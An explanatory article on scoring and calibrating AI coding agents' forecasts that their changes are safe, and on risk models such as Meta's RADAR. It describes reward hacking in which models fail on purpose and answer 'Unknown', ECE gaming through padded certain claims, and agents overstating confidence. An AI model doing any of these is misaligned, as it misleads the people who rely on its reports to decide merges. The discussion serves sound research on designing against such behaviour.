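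Plain right-or-wrong grading has the same effect. If a correct verdict earns a point, the agent that is 80% sure expects 0.8 points for answering "safe", 0.2 for "unsafe" and none for "I can't tell". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this distorts comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. Coding agents face this grading too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists SWE-bench, which uses unit tests to grade an agent's software repairs, among the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

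The other common rule is the log score. The penalty is −ln q if the claim comes true and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so its expected value is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the penalty is lowest.

Both proofs apply to the recorded outcome, which can be wrong. If the incident reviewer wrongly blames 2% of harmless changes, an agent that is 97% sure its change is harmless should report about 95%. The proofs also assume that the report doesn't affect the outcome, which is false if a low reported probability stops the merge.

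Competition can also weaken the incentive to report honestly. Some earthquake forecasters have been ranked with a "parimutuel gambling" score, which treats their forecasts as bets against each other. Those who gave the actual outcome an above-average probability win money from the rest. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If most of them overstate the risk, a forecaster does best by understating it, because it then collects the largest share each time no earthquake occurs. Agents that compete for shares of a fixed pot would have the same incentive to misreport. The Brier and log scores avoid this problem because an agent's score depends only on its own report and the outcome.

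### Rare failures

Strict propriety guarantees that honesty is best on average, but the margin can be small. Suppose a change is harmless with probability 0.97. The table gives the expected penalty for four possible reports.

| Reported chance of no incident | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.0307 | 0.150 |
| 0.97 (honest) | 0.0291 | 0.135 |
| 0.999 | 0.0299 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.0300 | unbounded |

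Suppose an agent believes an action has a 97% chance of causing no incident. Under the Brier score, claiming certainty raises its expected penalty by only 0.0009 compared with honestly reporting 0.97. Yet a company that accepts at most a 1% chance of an incident would reject the action after the honest report and approve it after the claim of certainty. Under the log score, reporting 0.999 raises the expected penalty by about half compared with the honest report, and reporting 1 makes it infinite.

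Chance can easily hide such a small difference. Over 100 independent claims like this, an agent that always reports 0.999 will get a better average Brier score than an honest agent if fewer than two of the changes fail, which happens about 19% of the time. Under the log score, it will do better only if none fail, which happens about 5% of the time. For still rarer events, even the log score needs a great deal of data. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 1 in 1,000 with one a third as high, over 10,000 cases. If the higher forecast is right, the expected number of events is ten. But observing ten events would not have been enough to prefer that forecast under either rule, because the confidence interval for the difference in scores would still have included zero. They recommend reporting that interval and accepting that the data are sometimes insufficient to show which forecaster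 is better.

*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score is unsuitable for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1/10, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1/4, even though a forecast of 0 means the event is impossible. In a similar case in the table, where the true probability is 0.97, a claim of certainty gets a better expected Brier score than a cautious 0.93 but a worse expected log score. This is because the Brier score depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, while the log score depends on their ratio. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk, such as in an alarm system, and the Brier score where it is less dangerous.

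The log score has its own serious weakness, because a single outcome can decide the result. An agent that reports 0.9999 and turns out wrong receives a penalty of 9.2, as much as an honest agent expects in total from 68 claims at 97%. That may be fair if the failure was real, but SZZ often identifies the wrong change as the cause, and one such mistake could ruin a good agent's record. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so a wrong label does much less damage. For claims about rare incidents, a reasonable compromise is to use the log score but cap reports at, say, 0.999, which limits the penalty to 6.9. A person should also check every recorded failure, since there will be few enough to make this practical.

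### Calibration and discrimination

A single score doesn't show what an agent is good or bad at. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 30 cause incidents, and it gives every change a 97% chance of causing no incident. The agent is perfectly calibrated, because 97% of the changes caused no incident. But its forecasts are useless for deciding which changes to review. Anyone who knew the overall failure rate could have made the same forecasts without reading any code.

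Suppose a second agent reports 99% for 900 of these changes, of which 9 fail, and 79% for the other 100, of which 21 fail. It is also perfectly calibrated. A company that requires 98% before it merges without review can now have a person review only the 100 changes rated 79% and catch 21 of the 30 failures. With the first agent's forecasts, it would have to review all 1,000.

The second agent has better discrimination, meaning that it gives higher probabilities to the changes that succeed. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). The first agent's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second agent's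 is 0.81.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts claims into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps between what the agent stated and what happened:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share that came true in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the total. Both agents have an ECE of zero.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 0.0291 for the first agent and 0.0255 for the second, and the whole difference comes from discrimination. AUROC ignores calibration. If the second agent had reported 60% and 40% instead of 99% and 79%, its AUROC would still be 0.81. A company with enough resolved claims can fix that kind of error fairly easily by measuring how often the agent's "60%" claims come true and relabelling them, but relabelling can't make the first agent's forecasts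 informative.

ECE is a poor training target because an agent can lower it by being less honest. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which honest forecasts have an ECE of at least one third, while a constant forecast of 50% has an ECE close to zero. This can happen when an honest forecaster rarely states the same probability twice. Each forecast then has its own bin, and a forecast of 60% is off by at least 40 points whatever happens.

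*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a subtler trick, in which a forecaster uses later, certain events to cover up earlier errors. Suppose an agent makes ten claims at 90% confidence and only eight come true. It then corrects ten spelling mistakes in comments and reports a 90% chance that each edit is harmless, though it is practically certain of this. Now 18 of its 20 claims at 90% have come true, and its ECE is zero. The paper proves that when forecasts are made one after another, no calibration measure that meets its basic requirements can make honesty exactly optimal, though some come close.

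Many studies use ten bins of equal width. When failures are rare, these would put nearly every "safe to merge" claim in the top bin and average reports of 91% with reports of 99.9%. Narrower bins near 100% would help, but each needs enough claims to contain some failures.

### The bare claim as a threshold

Agents seldom state a probability, and many users don't want one. It is still possible to score the bare claim "safe to merge" so that it has a definite meaning. Give the agent 1 point if it makes the claim and is right, −19 if it makes the claim and is wrong, and 0 if it doesn't make the claim. The expected score for making it is

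p − 19(1 − p) = 20p − 19,

which is positive only if p is above 0.95. For a penalty of L points in general, Kalai and colleagues give the threshold as L/(1 + L). This matches the earlier rule that merging makes sense when the chance of failure is below B/L, which here is 1/20.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalties into the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". Otherwise the agent has to guess how sure it needs to be. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, without any instruction on this point, became more likely to answer than to abstain at a confidence of about 77%. An agent that claimed "safe to merge" at 77% confidence would lose an average of 3.6 points per claim.

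Telling a model the penalties doesn't ensure that it acts on them well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence changed little when the penalty for errors rose. This is as it should be, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. But the models scored lower than they would have if they had answered whenever their stated confidence justified it.

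This suggests separating the estimate from the decision, and Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on factual questions. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning to answer or abstain at a given threshold. Separately, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector to estimate whether each answer was correct and release it only if the estimate was above the threshold. Compared with using the original model's own confidence, with both calibrated, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, though the training runs were small. On a second set of questions, for which the selector had not been calibrated, the selector did worse than a system that never answers. A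 company that calibrates a selector on one codebase should therefore check it again before using it on another.

Even when an agent applies a 95% threshold perfectly, it makes the same bare claim at 95.1% and at 99.99%, so a team that needs 99% can't use the claim. Teams with either threshold can use a stated probability. A theorem that Schervish published in 1989 gives an exact relation between scoring probabilities and scoring threshold claims. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out, practically every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses from decisions at all possible thresholds, and the rules differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the log score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

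The Brier score barely penalises an agent that believes 97% but reports 100%, because the false report changes only decisions with thresholds between those two values, which make up 3% of the total weight. If all of a company's merge decisions have thresholds in that range, it should choose a scoring rule that puts more weight there.

### Rewarding the change and the forecast together

So far, the model has only forecast the outcome of a given change. In training, it also writes the change. The expected Brier penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), which is zero when the change is certain to succeed (p = 1) but also when it is certain to fail (p = 0). A model trained on the Brier score alone could therefore get a perfect score by writing code that is certain to fail and reporting a 0% chance of success.

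Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a reward for being correct. Their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

R = x − (q − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Whatever the agent has written, it does best to report q = p, and it then expects p². Since p² rises with p, it also does best to write the change most likely to succeed. An honest agent expects 0.94 at a success rate of 97% and 0.25 at an even chance. Failing on purpose and saying so earns exactly 0.

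*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives Damani and colleagues' reward from threshold claims. The derivation is short with the threshold reward from Terven and colleagues' experiment, which is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose the agent reports q, and its claim counts as asserted whenever the threshold t is below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the agent earns q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is Damani and colleagues' reward. Training on that reward therefore amounts to training on threshold claims with every threshold equally likely.

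For code changes, x should mean that the change does what the task required and causes no incident. If x meant only "no incident", an agent could submit an empty pull request, which breaks nothing, report 100% and get the maximum reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares four versions of the model, and the last column shows the average calibration error on six other datasets.

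| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The second row's numbers are exactly those of a model that always reports 100% confidence and is wrong 37% of the time. Adding the Brier penalty removed nearly all of the expected calibration error (ECE) but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

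The improvement carried over only partly to other datasets. An ECE of 0.21 means that stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so a claim of 97% would be unreliable. Damani and colleagues also note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

The separate classifier did nearly as well, and it may suit a company that only wants forecasts about changes that already exist. Such a classifier can use a proper scoring rule directly as its training loss. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), who design small models for routine decisions within one organisation, point out in *Narrow Decision Models* that this method reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the sampling noise.

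*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several answers at once. The model lists several candidates, such as three possible diagnoses for a patient, and gives each a confidence, which is scored with a separate Brier penalty. An agent could likewise attach separate probabilities to "no incident" and "latency falls by 20%", and the company could check each claim at a different time.

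### Rewards that pay for failure

It might seem natural to replace the Brier penalty with the log score, given how much better the log score handles rare failures. The expected reward for an honest agent is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At an even chance of success, an agent that honestly reports 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. It would do better to fail on purpose and report 0%, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule can always be combined safely with a large enough reward for correctness, but their proof doesn't cover the log score, which is unbounded.

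They didn't show this happening in training on realistic data, but Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Tan's group calls it "confidence reward hacking" and trained three small models with various rewards to see when it occurs. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The second column gives the chance of success below which the model earns more reward on average by failing on purpose.

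| Reward | Failing pays below | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 times the log penalty | about 1% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
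| Brier penalty alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results follow the theory closely. When failing earned a higher expected reward only below some chance of success, the model lost a larger share of its accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones, and towards the end of training it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The hacking didn't appear on the original HotpotQA, where the model had all the paragraphs it needed. Accuracy there was 64.7% under the full log penalty, compared with 65.7% for correctness only, so a team that tested such a reward on easy tasks might miss the problem.

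For changes that succeed 97% of the time, an honest agent under the full log penalty expects about 0.84, far more than the 0 it would get for failing. But on difficult tasks in the same training set, where its chance of success is poor, the model could learn to give up. The Brier version avoids that danger but has the weakness described above. Under it, an agent gains about 0.02 by raising its success rate from 97% to 98%, but only 0.0009 by reporting its true 97% success rate instead of claiming 100%. Training would therefore put about twenty times more pressure on writing safer code than on reporting the remaining risk.

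Tan and colleagues also tested a reward meant to combine the advantages of both. It gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An agent never gains by failing on purpose, and one that reports 99.9% when the truth is 97% loses 0.073, almost exactly what it would lose under the log score. This reward produced well-calibrated models on some datasets. Accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was only slightly lower than with correctness alone, but on the easy DeepMath questions it was 33.1%, compared with 53.1%. Since the reward gives no incentive to fail, the drop is probably related to how learning proceeds under such steep penalties. The experiments also used small models that answered one question at a time and received the result immediately, so it is unclear which reward would work best for an agent that edits code for an hour and waits a month for the outcome.

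## How well do agents and risk models predict what a change will do?

Forecasts about a change can come from the agent or from a risk model. The agent can state how likely its work is to succeed. A risk model, trained on a company's past changes and incidents, estimates how likely a new change is to cause harm. Researchers have tested both, but on different questions. Agents predicted whether a change would pass a set of tests, while risk models predicted what would happen after the merge.

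### What agents say about their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. An attempt succeeded if it passed the benchmark's tests, which the agents couldn't see.

The forecasts came from a second copy of the same model. Before the attempt, this copy could read the repository and its history but not run any code. During the attempt, it read the record so far at three checkpoints. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch, again without running anything. In one variant of this review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its forecast.

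| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
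| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of always stating the actual rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. For failed attempts, 62% of forecasts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%.

As the last two rows show, a forecaster that ignored the task and always gave the model's actual success rate would have done better than the model did, even when the model was most critical. Nobody knows that rate in advance, but a company could estimate it fairly well from a few dozen finished tasks.

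The forecasts did badly partly because they barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Forecasts made after the attempt had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its forecasts may have been moderately useful or slightly worse than guessing.

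In all three models, forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, even though the forecaster knew less. For Claude, the AUROC was 0.64 before (interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). Each difference could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode policy to the browser qutebrowser. The forecast beforehand was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

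Confidence during the attempt was no better guide. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed. A company that stopped runs when the forecast dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

### Looking for bugs, or just subtracting

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before forecasting lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration in all three models, at about twice the cost. Sometimes the reviewer found the actual fault. One failed patch for the website OpenLibrary added a field to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

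For GPT, however, the bug search seems to have lowered the forecasts without making them more informative, since they fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary forecasts, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more on failed patches than on successful ones (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8). This suggests that the search turned up real information, though the sample is too small to rule out chance.

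Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking, though. With an AUROC of 0.58, GPT's recalibrated forecasts must mostly be close to 35%, so they are little help in choosing which patches a person should read.

### Newer models

More recent results are somewhat better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, on two benchmarks of tasks done through shell commands. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

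Part of the improvement comes from easier tasks. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time on the easier benchmark, so it couldn't have overestimated by more than 27 points on average. Its Brier score there was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.20 or better by always stating 73%.

GLM-5.2 did better at judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave it 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and took the one it rated highest. That attempt succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a random choice and 85.0% for a perfect judge. The records of these attempts included error messages and test output, which the reviewers in Kaddour's experiment didn't have. Choosing between attempts at the same task may also be easier than judging which of many different changes will fail.

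Models from different companies also differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The results suggest that large overconfidence isn't inevitable in a capable model, though the test used questions rather than code changes.

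### Reading the model's internal states

A model may hold information about its chances of success that its stated estimate doesn't reflect. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model's attempt at a task will succeed.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built a probe from the points where an agent commits to an action, such as a shell command or a database query. They took the final layer's activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the whole attempt, compressed the result to 64 numbers and fit a logistic regression to attempts with known outcomes. They then tested the probe on other attempts.

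Across three models and three types of task (Bash, SQL and Python), the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. In eight of the nine comparisons, it beat a predictor based on the probabilities the model gave its own tokens during the attempt. In all nine, its Brier score was also better than the score from always stating the success rate, a baseline that the prompted forecasts in Kaddour's experiment did not beat.

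Mammen and colleagues didn't compare the probe with the models' stated confidence, so some of its advantage over prompting may come from being trained on labelled examples. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and no attempt lasted longer than ten turns. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company usually doesn't have when it rents the model from a provider.

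### Passing hidden tests and causing no incident

All the software studies above test predictions of whether an attempt will pass a benchmark's checks, not of what would happen if someone merged the change and used it for a month. They therefore don't directly measure how well agents can forecast whether a change will break the deployment.

A change can pass every test and fail later, as the date function did, or fail the tests and do no harm. The OpenLibrary patch didn't add a field to a response, but the response had never contained that field, so merging the patch would probably have disappointed somebody without causing an incident.

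Success is also much rarer in Kaddour's experiment, where about a quarter of attempts succeeded, than at Meta, where about 998 changes in 1,000 cause no outage. An estimate of 92% would be far too high in the first setting and far too low in the second, where it would imply an 8% chance of an outage, forty times the usual risk. The overconfidence measured in the experiment therefore can't simply be carried over to incidents, and subtracting 40 points from an agent's estimate that a change is safe to merge would make no sense.

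The poor discrimination may carry over. If a reviewer can't tell from the code which patches fail an existing test, there is little reason to expect it to tell which will fail under conditions nobody has written down. But this is an inference, and the reviewers in that experiment couldn't run the code.

### A model trained on past incidents

Meta's Diff Risk Score directly predicts the consequences of code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an alternative to code freezes, periods such as the days around Black Friday when Meta stopped nearly all changes. If a model could identify the riskiest changes, Meta could hold back only those.

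The first version was a logistic regression with about a dozen inputs, chosen from nearly 100. They include how much of a file the change alters, how many files it touches, how many people have edited them, how complex the code is, whether the file or its folder has been involved in an incident before, whether it belongs to a critical service, and how many changes the author has landed. The model doesn't take the code itself as input, so a change that only adds a comment can look risky because it touches a file with past incidents.

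The second version is a language model that reads a change's title, its author's test plan and the code. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned it on past changes to output 1 if the change caused an incident and 0 if it didn't, and used the probability of the token "1" as the score. The labels are unusually good because area experts at Meta identify the cause of each incident, whereas most research relies on noisy methods like SZZ. The model was trained on older changes and tested on 181,052 newer ones, 305 of which had caused an incident.

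| Share of incident-causing changes found in | riskiest 5% | riskiest 10% | riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, a later paper, gives a higher figure. It says the score is optimised for results such as flagging 10% of changes while catching 60% of those that cause incidents, but it doesn't report a test of this. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) still cite "over 40%" in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*.

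Even when the flagged tenth of changes includes 60% of those that cause incidents, nearly all the warnings are false. Suppose 200 of 100,000 changes cause an incident. The 10,000 flagged changes include 120 of these, a rate of 1.2%, and the other 90,000 include 80, a rate of 0.09%. A flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but almost 99% of flagged changes are harmless. Whether a review is justified depends on how much harm an incident does and how long the review takes. If an incident wastes 1,000 hours of work and a one-hour review would prevent it, reviewing the flagged changes is clearly worthwhile, and reviewing the others roughly breaks even.

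The score ranks changes by risk but isn't the probability that a change will cause an incident. Because incidents are rare, Abreu and colleagues resampled the training data until one in six changes had caused an incident. A model trained on that data will greatly overstate the risk unless someone corrects for the resampling. Meta avoids the problem by using percentiles, so that "P20" means the safest 20% of changes. Percentiles work for deciding which changes to look at first, but they don't show whether the safest 20% are safe enough.

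### How RADAR approves a change

Meta uses the score in RADAR, a system that reviews changes and lands some of them without a person. Many of these changes come from a coding agent called RACER, which works from prepared prompts, or runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A RACER change has to pass several layers:

1. The runbook needs a good record. In the past 60 days its changes must have caused no production incident, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected them. A daily cap limits how many changes it can land.
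2. Some code is off limits. Open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law and code that requires additional reviews all go to a person.
3. The Diff Risk Score must be low enough. The change must be in the safest 50% if the runbook is on a list of trusted ones, and in the safest 20% otherwise.
4. A language model reads the code and sorts every part of the change into predefined categories. Deleting dead code and adding tests count as safe, while a logic error or a security weakness counts as a risk. The model approves only if everything is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
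5. The approved change waits for a set time before it lands, and a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any check goes to human review. Changes that a fixed script generates can skip the risk score and the language model once someone has approved the script. For code that people write, the default threshold is much stricter, at the safest 5%, and a change that passes may land before its review.

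The layers use different evidence, which is sensible because a runbook with a perfect record can still produce a bad change. But *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* doesn't report how many incidents each layer prevents. Stated confidence like the "8 out of 10" barely separated good patches from bad in Kaddour's experiment. One organisation within Meta effectively turns off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model.

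### One fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. The changes it reviews have a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the production incident rate.

This doesn't show that RADAR made anything safer, because RADAR picks the safer changes. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the half of changes that the Diff Risk Score rated safer contained only 11.5% of those that caused incidents. If Meta had approved that half and done nothing else, the approved changes would have had about an eighth of the incident rate of the others. RADAR also selects for routine jobs, proven runbooks and unproblematic code, so selection could plausibly account for the whole difference.

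A smaller problem is that Meta reports both rates as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including any that never landed and so couldn't cause an incident. This understates the rates by a factor of 1.6 at most. The number of incidents is also small. If 2 in 1,000 other changes cause incidents, a fiftieth of that rate is about 20 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed, and blaming the wrong change in a few cases would noticeably alter the ratio.

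Meta would need to know how often the same changes would have caused incidents if people had reviewed them. The closest evidence is a footnote reporting that experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that human review wouldn't have prevented them. But this is a judgement in hindsight about a few cases. Randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers would be a better test.

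RADAR's approval is also a forecast that a change is safe to land, and it has done very well. Incidents among the changes it handles are extremely rare, whatever the reason. This may be enough for a company that only wants to know which changes it can stop reading. It is less clear how far the policy can expand. Meta has already relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and says that safety didn't suffer, but it doesn't give separate incident rates for before and after.

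### Prime Video's model

Amazon's Prime Video also freezes its code during live sport. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a change's risk from the change alone, without information about the author or the file's past. This protects engineers' privacy and lets the model work on new projects. Its 28 features include the code's complexity, how deeply its conditions are nested and how many style rules it breaks. A language model extracts most of the features, and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, makes the prediction.

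On 2,980 changes, of which 149 had caused an incident, the model found 78.8% of the risky ones, and 92.6% of its warnings were right. When Kurup and colleagues instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the change, its description, the features and some examples, Claude found almost as many of the risky changes (77.9%), but only 15.7% of its warnings were right. Complexity predicted risk much better than size did. The F1 score was 0.81 with only the features that describe the code's structure and 0.57 with only those that count changed lines and files.

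These results look far better than Meta's but are probably inflated. Kurup and colleagues split the changes into training and test sets at random, not by date, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting. The risky changes also seem to come from only about 100 code reviews, and changes from the same review may have ended up in both sets.

There is some evidence that this matters. Kurup and colleagues also tested their method on ApacheJIT, a public collection of changes to Apache software, where it found 87.5% of the faulty changes and wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. In *DRS-OSS*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) trained a language model on the code, commit messages and history from the same collection, then tested it on later changes. It found 84% of the faulty changes but wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean ones. The samples differ, but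 it would be surprising if the 28 simple features Kurup and colleagues used really produced a false alarm rate one-tenth as high. Prime Video still plans to run its model silently during live events, which would be a fairer test.

### The file's history and the code's content

In their first study of how long agents' code survives, Rahman and colleagues took 6,661 files that agents' pull requests had changed and tried to predict, at the time of the merge, whether anyone would modify each file again within the study period. Models that used the words in the code reached an AUROC of 0.70. A simple regression on only the file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months reached 0.78.

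The words didn't help find the lines that would change, either. Of the 10% of lines the model ranked highest in each file, 36.7% were later modified, compared with 39.7% for the longest lines. Predicting when a file would change worked only a little better than guessing.

Modifying a file doesn't mean its code failed, and it is hardly surprising that people keep editing large, busy files. The models also represented code as counts of words and short phrases, which don't capture what the program does, so the result doesn't show that the content of code is useless for prediction.

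Meta's results suggest the opposite, since the language model did worse than the regression until it learned from past incidents, and then did much better. In Prime Video's experiment, too, a general model given a few examples did far worse than a small model trained on thousands of outcomes. To predict which changes will cause incidents, a forecaster apparently needs to learn which kinds of change have caused them at that company, as well as read code well. But Meta's language models date from 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so a current model may need less of this training.

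### What each forecaster knows

A risk model can use the record of how often things have gone wrong with the file, the runbook and the service, so it starts from a realistic base rate. An agent usually finishes its work before any consequence appears, so it has no such record unless somebody provides one. The forecasters in Kaddour's experiment could read the repository's history and were still badly overconfident, but a history of edits doesn't show which edits caused incidents.

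The agent has information about how it made this particular change, including what it tried first, which test it skipped and which instruction it had to guess at. While rewriting the date function, it may have noticed that the old version handled a format no test covered. Meta's inputs wouldn't include that unless the agent wrote it down. The reviewers who judged finished patches in Kaddour's experiment were also fresh copies that hadn't done the work, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an author could reveal afterwards.

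A single confidence rating can hide what an agent is unsure about. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate separately how sure they were of their next action and how sure they were that the request was complete. Half of the tasks had missing details. On simulated household tasks, the agents' F1 score for asking for clarification when it was needed was 73% higher with separate ratings than with a single one, averaged over five models. A coding agent could report "I am unsure whether old date formats still occur", which a person can check.

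Such explanations are hard to get from risk models. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the parts of a change that the Diff Risk Score's language model had attended to most. In 54% of cases, the top two blocks, which made up about a quarter of the changed lines, included a line that caused the outage. Of 55 responses from engineers, 48 were negative, often because the tool had highlighted test files or boilerplate.

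The two forecasts can be combined by starting from the risk model's probability and adjusting it for what the agent reports. In terms of odds, the chance of an incident divided by the chance of none,

new odds = old odds × (how often agents report a doubt before an incident ÷ how often they report one otherwise).
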